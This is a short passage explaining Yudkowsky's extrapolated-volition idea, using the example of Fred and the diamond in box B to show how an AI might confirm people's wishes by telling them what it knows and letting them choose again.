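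For many wishes, the AI could tell people what it knows. If it told Fred that the diamond was in box B and let him choose again, he would presumably ask for B. His new request would confirm the prediction and give the AI permission to act on it, so nobody would have to rely on what he would have wanted. This would not work for infants, or for wishes so distant that nobody alive could understand the explanation. Among billions of people, some would hear the explanation and still refuse. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to argue with them, because he thinks people should work out their own philosophies rather than ask a machine what they would believe.
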